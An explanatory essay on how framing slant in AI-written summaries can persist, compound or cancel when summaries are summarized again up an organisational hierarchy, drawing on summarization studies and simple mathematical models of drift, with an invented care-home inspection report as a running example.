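# How framing slant builds up when AI summaries are summarized again up a hierarchy

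## Framing, slant and the chain of summaries

In large organisations, staff close to the work write reports, managers condense them for directors, and the directors' offices condense them again for a minister or chief executive. Some government departments now give part of this work to AI language models, so a model may condense what another model has already condensed. A summary can favour one reading of the facts even when every statement in it is accurate, which communication researchers call framing. It is less clear what happens to framing when one summary feeds the next. A small preference in selection or wording might grow from level to level, stay the same after the first level, or be offset by later preferences.

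### Framing and slant

In *Framing*, the American communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gave a widely used definition of framing as selection and salience. A writer picks out some aspects of a matter and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, and so promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. In his main example, the "cold war" frame, American reporters singled out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause and presented support for the other side as the remedy. Placement and repetition raise salience. Omission matters as much, because readers cannot weigh an interpretation they never see. Entman also thought that reporters could follow the rules of objective journalism and still convey one dominant frame, because a few scattered contrary facts do not challenge it.

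Slant is how far, and in what direction, a summary's framing differs from that of its source, the original text at the bottom of the stack. A gloomy summary of an equally gloomy report therefore has no slant. Selection is the part of slant that comes from what the writer keeps and leaves out. The rest comes from how the writer words and orders what remains, and how much space each point gets.

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of framing. An equivalence frame states the same fact in different but logically equivalent words, such as "two-thirds of voters favour the policy" or "one-third oppose it". An emphasis frame emphasizes a different fact, as when one politician talks about how homelessness affects children and another about what it costs the emergency services. Either kind can change what readers decide. A review that Brugman cites found that about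 nine in ten of the frames in past political-communication experiments were emphasis frames.

An invented inspection report of about 100 words contains room for both:

> Inspectors visited Ashgrove House, a care home, on 4 March. Of the 40 medication records they checked, 36 were complete and 4 lacked a signature. Staffing met the required level on 27 of the 30 days reviewed. Two residents said night staff had not answered call bells; the manager said a faulty panel, which the home has since replaced, may have been the cause. The kitchen passed its hygiene check. One fire door did not close fully, a fault the home had reported to its contractor in January. Inspectors found no evidence of harm to residents. They recommend a return visit within six months.

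With a limit of 40 words, one writer might produce version A:

> Nine in ten medication records at Ashgrove House were complete, staffing met the required level on 27 of 30 days, and inspectors found no evidence of harm to residents. They recommend a return visit within six months.

Another might produce version B:

> One in ten medication records at Ashgrove House lacked a signature, two residents said night staff had not answered call bells, and a fire door did not close fully. Inspectors recommend a return visit within six months.

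A fact-checker comparing the two versions with the inspection report would pass both. The opening clauses are equivalence framing, since 36 complete records out of 40 and 4 incomplete ones are the same finding. The details between those clauses and the recommendation are emphasis framing. Version A covers staffing and the absence of harm, while version B covers the bells and the fire door. A reader of A would probably conclude that the home is fine, and a reader of B would probably ask about the door.

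The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp. Brugman reports an argument by the psychologists Sher and McKenzie that logically equivalent wordings can still convey different information, because a speaker's choice of wording hints at what the speaker thinks. Someone who reads that one record in ten lacked a signature may reasonably infer that the writer found the number high. If a language model chose the wording, the reader draws the same inference with much less justification.

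A summary that mentions both sides can still be slanted. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) point out in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* that an answer can cover opposing views correctly and still favour one by giving it more space, putting it first or raising the other only to dismiss it. "Although two residents complained about call bells, inspectors found no evidence of harm" and "Although inspectors found no evidence of harm, two residents complained about call bells" contain the same two facts, but most readers will take the second half of each as the main point.

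The same thing happens in real summaries. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by people and by models. For an article about mislabelled meat in South Africa, the human summary lists the animals whose meat had been sold in shops as burgers and sausages. One model instead described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries fit the facts. The usual measures of summary quality check factual accuracy, coherence and coverage, and they largely miss this kind of shift.

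### How a language model shortens a text

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the instruction, the source and what it has already written. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it and repeats the process until the summary ends. Training on large amounts of human writing, and then on ratings of the model's answers, shapes those probabilities. The procedure doesn't require the model to list the source's facts and weigh each one. Some models do write a plan first, but they also produce it one token at a time. Whether the summary mentions the fire door or the staffing record depends on which sentence is more probable at that point.

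A length limit forces some such choice. The Ashgrove report contains about eight separate findings and recommendations, and only four fit in 40 words. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarize the same documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words and tracked which questions a reader could still answer from each version. Even the 10-word summaries of clinical trial abstracts kept the study's topic and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. The abstracts averaged only 290 words, yet GPT-4o's 200-word summaries lacked about a fifth of the content the researchers tracked.

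Repeated runs of the same model ranked the questions almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the correlation with human ratings of importance averaged only 0.24. Three physicians rated the statistical results of a trial 5 out of 5 for importance, while the models' behaviour implied a rating of 2.5. The human ratings record what people believe matters, which may differ from what they would put into a summary. If a model drops the same kind of content every time, its omissions will not average out across a stack of summaries the way random ones might.

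With a higher word limit, models include more of the relevant arguments but still leave many out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked eight models 28 contested questions under several word limits and counted how many arguments from a reference list each answer put forward. Answers covered a smaller share of the list under tighter limits, and no model reached 60 per cent even with 1,000 words available. The models were answering questions directly, not condensing a source text.

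### A chain of four layers

A layer is one act of summarizing or rewriting, by a model or a person. A chain is a sequence of layers in which each layer receives only the output of the layer below. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting by models as a Markov chain, in which the next text depends on the current one and not on earlier ones.

Suppose the inspectorate behind the Ashgrove visit has four layers above the inspection report, which is the source.

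| Layer | What it receives | What it writes | What the layers above can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Field report | The inspection report | 40 words on the home | Every finding that the field report leaves out |
| 2. Team summary | Field reports on a dozen homes | One line per home | The counts behind phrases such as "largely in order" |
| 3. Directorate briefing | Summaries from several teams | A paragraph on the region | Which home had which problem |
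| 4. Minister's note | Briefings from the directorates | A sentence or two on care homes | How far the regions differ |

If the field report is version A, the team summary might read "Ashgrove House: records and staffing largely in order, return visit due." The directorate briefing might then say that most homes in the region are in order, and the minister's note might say that inspections raised no major concerns. Each text is a fair summary of its input. Only a comparison with the inspection report shows that the fire door is no longer mentioned. Drift, the change in slant from layer to layer, is therefore always measured against the source, never against the layer below.

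A later writer can reverse an equivalence frame as long as the number survives. From "nine in ten complete", the team can still work out that one in ten was not, but they can't do so from "largely in order". An omitted fact, by contrast, is lost to later writers immediately, because rewording version A can't recover the missing fact about the fire door. A model at layer 2 could add a guess that an old building has some fault, but the guess would come from its training rather than from information about Ashgrove.

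Information theory has a general form of this point, the data processing inequality, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies it to systems in which models work on each other's outputs over several rounds. Write $E$ for the original evidence and $O^t$ for the text after round $t$. The mutual information $I(E; O^t)$ measures how much the text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the evidence. If each round works only from the text of the round before, then

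$$I(E; O^{t+1}) \le I(E; O^t).$$

Later rounds can keep what is left or lose more of it. According to the paper, rounds that summarize always lose some information, because different inputs can lead to the same output. Version A, for example, would be an equally good summary of an inspection that found a working fire door. A step with direct access to the evidence can recover what was lost. The inequality limits information but not slant. A chain could lose most of its content evenly on both sides, and a layer that loses nothing of substance can still add slant by its choice of words.

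AI pipelines can become much less accurate when later stages can't read the original source. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran mathematics problems through pipelines of model calls and varied only whether the later stages could still read the original problem. In the worst case, a model solved 15.0 per cent of problems when each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5 per cent when every stage also saw the problem. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on average when hand-overs condensed the problem, compared with 4 when they restated it in full. Adding padding of similar length, with the problem's words blanked out, recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the missing content caused the loss. On all seven models in that part of the study, showing the problem to the stage after the lossy hand-over helped more than showing it to the stage before.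 These figures are weak evidence about slant, because a briefing doesn't have one right answer as a mathematics problem does, but the loss of access works the same way.

Some facts disappear from summaries without a model judging them unimportant. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, through a running summary that a model rewrote after every session. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the brand had moved from 40 to 93 per cent of the way through it. The next rewrites all exceeded the word limit, so the software cut them from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35.

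### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI summaries often run three questions together. One is whether a single summary is slanted. Another is whether that slant persists, so that it is still present some layers later. The third is whether it compounds, which means that slant measured against the source is larger after several layers than after one. Suppose raters score every text from −10 (alarming) to +10 (reassuring), and the inspection report scores 0. Slant could then take any of these invented courses:

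| Course | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | +3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Persists | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Compounds, then levels off | +3 | +5 | +6 | +6 |
| Starts late and compounds | 0 | +1 | +3 | +5 |

An auditor who checks only field reports gets the same result for the first three courses and a clean result for the fourth, even though the fourth ends up nearly as slanted as the third. An auditor who checks only the minister's note can't tell whether a score of +3 came from one biased layer or from four. A score that returns to zero doesn't restore the facts that were left out. If a team reads version A and drops the good staffing figures as well, its line about Ashgrove House may be balanced but will still omit the fire door.

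Experiments support distinguishing the effect of one step from the effect of many. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts through chains of 50 model calls, with each call receiving only the previous output. The difficulty of a text hardly changed after one call but changed dramatically over the chain. How positive a text sounded stayed largely the same when models were told to rephrase it without changing the meaning. In one comparison of toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), Mistral-7B looked better than Llama3-8B after the first call but much worse after nine, so a single-output test would have favored the wrong model for a chain. The models are now old and did not have to shorten the texts, so the results support the distinction more than they predict what would happen in a ministry.

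Drift can also persist without growing further. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models strayed from a reference over repeated rewriting and long conversations, and found that the distance settled at a finite level, which reminders of the goal could lower. But distance doesn't measure the direction of a slant, so a chain of summaries can stay equally far from its source while its slant reverses.

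Losing details can also slant a summary, even if no layer is biased. For *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers planted 20 project decisions in a long conversation, each a departure from common practice, such as a retry limit of 7 where 3 is usual. They had a model summarize the conversation, continued the work, and then had the summary itself summarized. After three rounds, 53 per cent of the decisions were gone. Because each decision was an exception, each loss moved the record towards common practice. Inspection findings, such as a fire door that does not close, are exceptions too, so losing them could make the summaries more reassuring at every layer.

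## What a single AI summary does to the slant of its source

Researchers usually test summaries one layer at a time, by giving a model a text that a person wrote and scoring its summary. To measure slant, they need to compare the summary with its source, not with another summary, and use a score that shows direction. Suppose a model moves half of a stack of inspection reports two points towards reassuring, on the scale from −10 to +10 used above, and the other half two points towards alarming. Its average push is zero, even though it changed every report. This average is the per-layer bias, written *b*, which is the net push that a single layer adds in one direction. Few studies report it, though some publish enough detail to calculate it.

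### How often summaries carry a frame

*Frame In, Frame Out* (FIFO), the benchmark behind the example of the mislabelled meat, counts how many summaries carry a frame. Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the article through an identifiable interpretive lens, whether by emphasis, omission, evaluative wording or assigning blame. An expert in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries as a check, and the researchers adjusted the rates for errors in the models' votes.

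About 53 per cent of the human-written summaries of political news in the same dataset carried a frame, as did 31 per cent of those on health and science. Nearly all the larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, exceeded the human rate in political news, and many exceeded it in health and science too. Small older models often fell below the human rate, but Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that many of these models' sentences were too poor to convey a frame.

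Large systems framed more than small ones overall, but within a family of models the bigger versions framed slightly less (a correlation of −0.44). Training seems to matter more than size. Models with extra training on this dataset's human summaries framed 8 to 19 percentage points less than their base versions. A department with many carefully edited summaries could try the same training, although the systems in FIFO run from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and a current model may respond differently.

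These rates don't measure slant, because a summary counts as framed even if it only keeps its article's frame. The labels also have no direction, so a "growing scandal" and a "landmark success" count the same. FIFO therefore shows that large models often add or keep an interpretation where a human writer would have just stated the event, but it gives no value for *b*.

### Changes of tone that offset each other

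In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) compared summaries with their sources. Four models summarized 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Tone is only a rough stand-in for framing, but it can show whether a summary is more positive or negative than its source.

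The label changed in 21.86 per cent of cases on average. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) later published an expanded version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which reports an average of 26.42 per cent across more models. The table below shows the earlier version's results by direction of change, as percentages of texts. The last column is the share that became more positive minus the share that became more negative.

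| Material and model | Neutral to negative | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Positive to neutral | Between positive and negative | All changes | Net move towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.6 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 24.8 | +3.6 |
| Interviews, Llama-3-8B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 21.9 | +1.3 |
| Interviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.7 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 22.1 | +1.9 |
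| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 7.3 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 26.2 | +6.6 |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 16.0 | −0.2 |
| Reviews, Llama-3-8B | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 14.5 | −1.5 |
| Reviews, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 14.9 | +0.3 |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 | 34.5 | −13.1 |

GPT-3.5-turbo changed the tone of about a quarter of the interviews, moving 14.2 per cent up and 10.6 per cent down. Most of these changes cancelled out, so *b* can be small even when the rate of change is high. The changes cancel out only across the thousand interviews, which doesn't help someone who reads the summary of just one.

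Some of the changes in both directions are probably noise in the labels. If GPT-4o-mini labels a borderline interview neutral and a fair summary of it negative, the pair counts as a change. Such errors inflate the total number of changes more than the net change, because they occur in both directions.

The texts moved towards neutral more consistently than they moved up or down. In all eight rows of the table, more texts became neutral than stopped being neutral. With Phi-3-mini, 28.1 per cent of the reviews became neutral and only 2.4 per cent stopped being neutral. This would explain why the same model pushed interviews up and reviews down. The interviews that weren't neutral seem to have been mostly negative, and the reviews mostly positive, so a shift towards neutral gave *b* a different sign in each. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, report a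 similar flattening after training on human preferences, though only in small models. An inspectorate's reports are often critical, so the same shift would make their summaries more reassuring.

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 remedies. None worked in every case, according to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a news article from their university, UC San Diego. One remedy lowered the probability of negative words while the model was writing. That might well reduce the number of changed labels, but it pushes every text in the same direction. A team that tracked only the rate of change could increase *b* this way and record an improvement.

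### What comes first in the source

The same researchers looked for primacy bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes early in a text. They split each source into three equal parts and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to score how similar the summary was to each part. A summary counted as biased if its similarity to the first part exceeded its similarity to the middle part by more than 0.05. For $n$ summaries the score is

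$$\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left(s^{\text{first}}_i > s^{\text{middle}}_i + 0.05\right),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Alessa and colleagues found an average of 5.94 per cent in the early version, with slightly higher rates for reviews than for interviews, and 10.12 per cent in the published one.

I̶t is hard to know how much of this is a fault.

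An interviewer normally introduces the subject at the start, so a good summary should resemble the opening more than the middle. The score also doesn't count the summaries that favoured the middle by the same margin. And the average gaps are small. For GPT-3.5-turbo on interviews, the similarities were 0.840 for the beginning, 0.823 for the middle and 0.820 for the end.

Newer models still depend on the order of their source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five kinds of material, including European Union legislation. On all five, the models followed the order of the source more closely than the human writers did. This limits slant in one way, because a model that keeps the order adds less emphasis of its own, but it also gives more influence to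 whoever arranged the source. In the Ashgrove report, the fire door comes late, and a human summarizer who thought it serious might move it to the top. A model is less likely to move it, which makes a later layer that favours openings more likely to drop it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) raises the same concern about people who speak late in a debate.

### Conclusions broader than the study

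The clearest evidence of a push in one direction comes from summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the abstracts and articles they came from, all published in leading medical and general science journals. They looked for three ways of widening a conclusion:

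- a finding about a specified group becomes a statement about a whole category, as when "participants who had warm parents" turns into "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the past tense moves into the present;
- a description turns into a recommendation.

One trial concluded that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on particular treatments. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

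Two coders classified every text as having a broad or a restricted conclusion, and a third, who didn't know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion and 80 did not. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the newer models in the study did the following:

| Model | Restricted conclusions made broad (of 80) | Broad conclusions made restricted (of 20) | Net change per 100 abstracts |
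|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | +69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | +45 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | +20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | +11 |

ChatGPT-4o widened 16 conclusions for every one it narrowed, so these changes barely offset each other. Changes were more balanced in the interviews, where three of the four models made between six and nine changes towards negative for every ten towards positive, or came even closer to balance.

 

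Peters and Chin-Yee found no statistically significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of broad conclusions, from 20 to 40, and a larger sample might well have made that difference significant.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's net change rose from 26 to 67 per 100 abstracts, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7; temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the tendency to broaden conclusions comes from training on human ratings, because raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely, but they did not test this. Summaries can also drop words such as "may" and "suggests", which makes claims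 sound more certain.

People who summarize the same research don't necessarily broaden its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 100 full medical articles with their summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts condense new studies for other doctors. Those summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. Experts writing for other experts set a high standard, however, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

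Writing "reduces" instead of "reduced" in a single sentence is often a convention of style that misleads nobody. But the most common change in the study was the loss of a quantity or a specified group. Policy advice depends on those limits, since an official who reads that a treatment works will want to know who it works for.

### Political news

Results on political text are less settled. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, summarize 1,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right in equal numbers. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. When the prompt asked for a faithful summary, the summary's label matched the article's in only 38 to 44 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centre.

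Much of the mismatch in these figures comes from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than from models stripping out an article's political lean. Kennedy and colleagues also had it label 12,000 original articles, and its agreement with the reference labels was weak (a Cohen's kappa of 0.205, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With three equally common labels, that kappa corresponds to about 47 per cent agreement. Measured against that baseline, the summaries can account for a further loss of only some 3 to 9 percentage points. This range is approximate because the two samples of articles differed.

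The wording of the request had a much larger effect. When GPT-5 was asked for a left-leaning summary, the judge labelled the result left in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent labelled right when it was asked for a right-leaning one. Most other models showed the same asymmetry. An office that puts a preference into its prompt, even unintentionally, may therefore add more slant than the model would by default.

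*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found a shift away from the centre. Models received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles together, but only 4 to 22 per cent of their summaries leaned towards the centre, compared with 33 per cent in an even split. The Llama-3 models favoured the right, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models favoured the left and the largest one the centre-right. Combining several articles is a different task from condensing one, which may explain the disagreement. Outside summarization, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a leading model that answered matched questions on left- and right-wing topics with different emphasis and tone. Together, these tests don't support a single value of *b* for political lean, or even a consistent sign.

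### When the model only edits

A layer can also rewrite a text without shortening it much, as when an official asks a model to tidy a draft before sending it up the hierarchy. Abdulhai, White and colleagues studied this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), using 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

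The models made larger changes than the students, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes varied in direction. This happened even when the prompt asked the models for minimal edits or only grammar corrections. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns a doubt about the technology into a matter of timing. Abdulhai and colleagues measured direction with embeddings, which respond to style as well as meaning, so a shared direction doesn't by itself show a slant. After reading the essays, they concluded that the edits tended to favour self-driving cars.

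In their general revisions of the drafts, the models used 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative words than the originals, while the students changed either by less than 5 per cent. Yet in a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and those who let GPT-4o mini write much of the essay gave a neutral answer 69 per cent more often than those who had no model. People chose how much to rely on the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The two results are compatible, because a text can use stronger words on both sides and still reach a weaker conclusion.

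Abdulhai and colleagues also found a difference in selection. They compared 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference, with one human review and one AI-written review of each paper. Human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, and the AI-written reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The human and AI reviewers brought different matters in the same paper to the editor's attention, though a review isn't a summary.

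### The size and direction of the push

For the scope of a conclusion, *b* is clearly positive. A single layer made 11 to 69 more medical abstracts in every 100 sound broader than their authors had. For tone, *b* is much smaller, within 7 points of zero in seven of the eight tests by Alessa and colleagues, and its sign depends on whether the material is mostly good or bad news. Both figures count texts that changed category, so neither measures how far the average text moved on a scale such as −10 to +10.

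*b* also depends on the mix of conclusions a model is given. On the medical abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 restricted conclusions (17.5 per cent) and narrowed 3 of the 20 broad ones (15 per cent). The rates are nearly equal, so the net change was positive mainly because there were four times as many restricted conclusions. On an even mix, *b* would have been close to zero. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60 per cent of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 15 per cent of the broad ones, so it would still have pushed an even mix towards broad conclusions. The narrowing rates are rough because they come from only 20 abstracts, but they matter in a chain because the second layer receives a mix that the first has already changed.

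The models behind both sets of figures are old, and better ones may push the slant less. Liu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away. Human raters still ranked the human summary above each 2026 model's summary in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, and scored the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness. Those ratings don't show which way a summary slants, so they can't be used to update *b*. The tests also used news, reviews, essays and research papers, nearly all written by people. A model at layer 2 of a ministry's chain summarizes another model's summary of an official report, and it could push the slant of that kind of text more or less.

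## When a small bias grows, levels off or cancels over several layers

The push of a single layer isn't enough to predict how slanted the minister's note will be. The note also depends on what each layer does with the slant it receives. The share of existing slant that a layer passes on is its carry-over, written *s*. A layer with *s* = 0.8 keeps four-fifths of the incoming slant and then adds its own push, *b*. If $x_k$ is the slant after $k$ layers, then

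$$x_{k+1} = b + s\,x_k.$$

The source has no slant against itself, so $x_0 = 0$. The first layer produces $b$, the second $b + sb$, the third $b + sb + s^2b$, and so on. Summing this series gives

$$x_k = \frac{b(1-s^k)}{1-s},$$

or simply $kb$ when *s* = 1. If *s* lies between 0 and 1, $s^k$ shrinks towards zero and the slant approaches $b/(1-s)$. This limit is the fixed point of the equation: a layer that receives a text with exactly this much slant removes as much as it adds.

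The next table uses *b* = 0.05 on a scale from −1 (alarming) to +1 (reassuring), which is the earlier scale divided by ten. This push equals half a point on the earlier scale, too small for most readers to notice.

| Carry-over | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *s* = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.25 |
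| *s* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | none |
| *s* = 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.182 | 0.268 | 0.496 | none |

Slant levels off after the first layer only if *s* is close to zero, as it would be if every layer rewrote its input in the same house tone. With *s* = 0.8, slant builds over several layers and levels off at five times the amount the first layer adds. With *s* = 1.2, each layer exaggerates what it receives, for instance by turning "largely in order" into "no concerns". This growth is unlimited in theory, but a real scale has an end, which this chain would reach at the ninth layer. After two layers, the last three cases are still almost indistinguishable.

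Slant can also cancel if layers push in different directions. With *s* = 1, a layer that adds 0.05 and another that subtracts 0.05 cancel completely. With *s* = 0.8, the later layer has more influence because the earlier push has partly faded by the end of the chain. *b* can also include deliberate correction. *Drift No More?* models drift with a more general equation of this kind, in which a reminder of the goal subtracts some drift at each turn. With *s* = 0.8, a reminder that subtracted 0.01 from every layer's push would lower the limit by 0.05.

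### When the push depends on the source

A constant *b* is a simplification. The shift towards neutral in the tests of interviews and reviews suggests that a layer may instead move every text towards some fixed tone, its attractor. Suppose each layer moves a text one-fifth of the remaining distance to neutral. A gloomy report that starts at −0.6 moves to −0.48 after one layer and to −0.25 after four, so its slant relative to the source grows from +0.12 to +0.35. A cheerful report that starts at +0.6 acquires the same amount of slant in the opposite direction.

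The equation still holds for each report, with *s* = 0.8, but *b* now depends on the source. If the source has tone $y_0$ and the attractor is $y^*$, then

$$b = (1-s)(y^*-y_0),$$

and the slant approaches $y^* - y_0$, the whole distance from the source to the attractor. Perez and colleagues estimated attractors with a linear equation of this form. Opposite drifts cancel in an average, so an office that wants to know what happens to critical inspection reports has to test critical inspection reports.

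### Random variation

Real layers also vary from one run to the next. Suppose each layer adds a random disturbance that averages zero and has a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 0.1, twice the size of *b*. The average slant follows the same path as before, because the disturbances cancel across many texts. The texts themselves spread out. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, follows

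$$v_{k+1} = s^2 v_k + 0.01.$$

After four layers, the standard deviation has grown from 0.10 to 0.15 if *s* = 0.8, 0.20 if *s* = 1, and 0.27 if *s* = 1.2.

With *b* = 0 and *s* = 1, the notes have no slant on average, but a typical note is twice as far from its source after four layers as after one. Merging many reports can average out some of this drift. If there is also a bias, it becomes easier to see as layers are added. With *b* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and bell-shaped noise, about 69 per cent of texts lean towards reassuring after one layer and 84 per cent after four.

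### Claims that survive at different rates

Selection works on separate claims, so it needs its own arithmetic. Take a source with 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable claims. At each layer a favourable claim survives with probability 0.9 and an unfavourable one with probability 0.8. On average, this leaves:

| | Source | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
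| Favourable claims | 10 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Unfavourable claims | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Favourable share | 50% | 53% | 56% | 59% | 62% | 67% |

A shift from 50 to 53 per cent would pass most reviews, since it amounts to one claim out of 17. Each layer multiplies the ratio of favourable to unfavourable claims by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. This adds a constant to the logarithm of the ratio each time, so it is the *s* = 1 case in another form. As layers are added, the favourable share approaches 100 per cent while the number of claims approaches zero.

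Survival rates around 0.8 are plausible. In the experiment with planted project decisions, 47 per cent of the decisions survived three rounds of summarizing, or about 78 per cent per round if the rate was constant.

The rate probably isn't constant, though, and some claims may survive every layer. Suppose five claims on each side always survive, such as the recommendation and the headline figures, while each of the other five survives a layer with probability 0.8 if favourable and 0.6 if unfavourable. The first layer again leaves 9 favourable claims and 8 unfavourable ones, so a test of one layer can't distinguish this chain from the constant-rate one. But here the favourable share peaks just under 56 per cent at the fourth layer, then falls back towards 50 as the fragile claims on both sides disappear. If six favourable and three unfavourable claims always survived instead, the share would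 settle at two-thirds.

The balance depends on the ratio of the two survival rates, not their level. The calculation stops working when a layer merges several claims into one phrase, such as "largely in order", because the separate claims can no longer be counted.

### Multiplying a transition matrix

Some slant is easier to record as categories than as a number. A transition matrix lists the probability that a text in one category ends up in each category after a layer. In this invented example, the rows show the category before the layer and the columns the category after it, both in the order alarming, neutral, reassuring:

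$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3&0\\0.1&0.7&0.2\\0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

No alarming text becomes reassuring in one layer. In two layers it can go through neutral, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Multiplying the matrix by itself does this sum for every pair of categories at once, and squaring the result gives four layers:

$$P^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.42&0.06\\0.14&0.56&0.30\\0.02&0.30&0.68\end{pmatrix},\qquad P^4\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.47&0.20\\0.16&0.46&0.38\\0.07&0.38&0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

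After four layers, one alarming report in five reads as reassuring, which a test of single layers would never have shown. With more layers, the three rows become identical, at 14 per cent alarming, 43 per cent neutral and 43 per cent reassuring, so the text's category no longer depends on the source.

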